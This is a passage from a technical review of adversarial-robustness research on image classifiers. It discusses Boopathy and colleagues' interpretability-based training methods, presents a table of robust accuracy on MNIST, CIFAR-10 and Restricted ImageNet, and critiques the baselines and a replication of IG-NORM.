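S_y(x)-S_j(x) &\le \big[S_y(x)-S_y(x')\big]+\big[S_j(x')-S_j(x)\big] \\
&\le \|A_y(x)-A_y(x')\|_1+\|A_j(x)-A_j(x')\|_1,
\end{aligned}$$

where $A_y$ and $A_j$ are the maps for the two classes. If class $y$ leads class $j$ by 4 points on the clean image, an attack that makes $j$ win must change the two maps by at least 4 in total. Earlier researchers had found it easy to fool a classifier while keeping the map almost the same, but they had compared the maps of only one class. An attacker can leave the map for "monkey" nearly intact and win by raising the score for "fish", which changes the map for "fish".

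Boopathy and colleagues train on class activation maps, which satisfy completeness and take far less compute than IG. A defender doesn't know which class the attacker will choose, so the training loss includes the maps of all the wrong classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities on the perturbed image. The classification term in the training loss uses clean images only. Their method Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most. Int2 uses the perturbation that most increases the classification loss, as PGD adversarial training does, and penalizes how much it changes the maps.

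The next table shows accuracy under PGD with 200 iterations, measured on 200 test images. Restricted ImageNet is in the last column.

| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet subset, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| PGD training | 89.0% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.5% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 17.0% | – |
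| Int, correct class only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 6.5% | – |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 54.5% |
| Int2 with adversarial loss | 84.0% | 62.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% | – |

A network trained with Int can become robust without a classification loss on perturbed images. The version that compares only the correct class's maps did much worse on MNIST, which supports the argument for comparing the maps of two classes.

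Whether the gain comes from interpretability is less clear. The penalty is at least as large as the weighted changes in the class scores, by completeness, so it directly limits changes in the predictions, as IG-NORM's penalty does. Training a network with a penalty on the score changes alone would show whether the maps add anything. TRADES is the nearest equivalent in the comparison, since it penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities and computes no maps. It beat Int and Int2 on MNIST at the training budget of 0.3 but lost to both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

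Int2's lead on CIFAR-10 also depends on a weak baseline. PGD training scored 17% at 8/255, compared with 38% in Wang and Kong's experiments and 44% in those of Singh and colleagues. Int2's 29% is below both. Boopathy and colleagues also tested a smaller CIFAR-10 network against five attacks that none of the methods had used in training, based on changes such as artificial snow and JPEG compression. Int2 beat PGD training on one, tied on another and lost on three.

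Int and Int2 have a clearer advantage against perturbations larger than those used in training. On MNIST at 0.4, Int2 with an added adversarial loss kept 62% accuracy, while PGD training fell to 0%. The Restricted ImageNet comparison also uses perturbations larger than those in training, where the budget was 0.003, less than 1/255. Accuracy there fell steadily as the attack's budget grew, which is some evidence that misleading gradients did not weaken the attack, but a gradient-free attack would be a better check. Int and Int2 also had about 13 points lower natural accuracy than PGD training on that dataset.

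Boopathy and colleagues also independently retrained both of Chen and colleagues' methods on MNIST. IG-SUM-NORM reached 88.0% at a budget of 0.3, close to the original 88.17%, but IG-NORM reached only 0.5%, compared with the original 81.43%. IG-NORM still protected against smaller perturbations, scoring 89.5% at a budget of 0.1, where the ordinary network scored 4.5%. Boopathy and colleagues used a different network and ran the attack for twice as many iterations, but these changes did little harm to IG-SUM-NORM or PGD training. A more likely cause is the optimization failure described earlier, since IG-NORM's penalty limits the loss only if training makes the penalty small.
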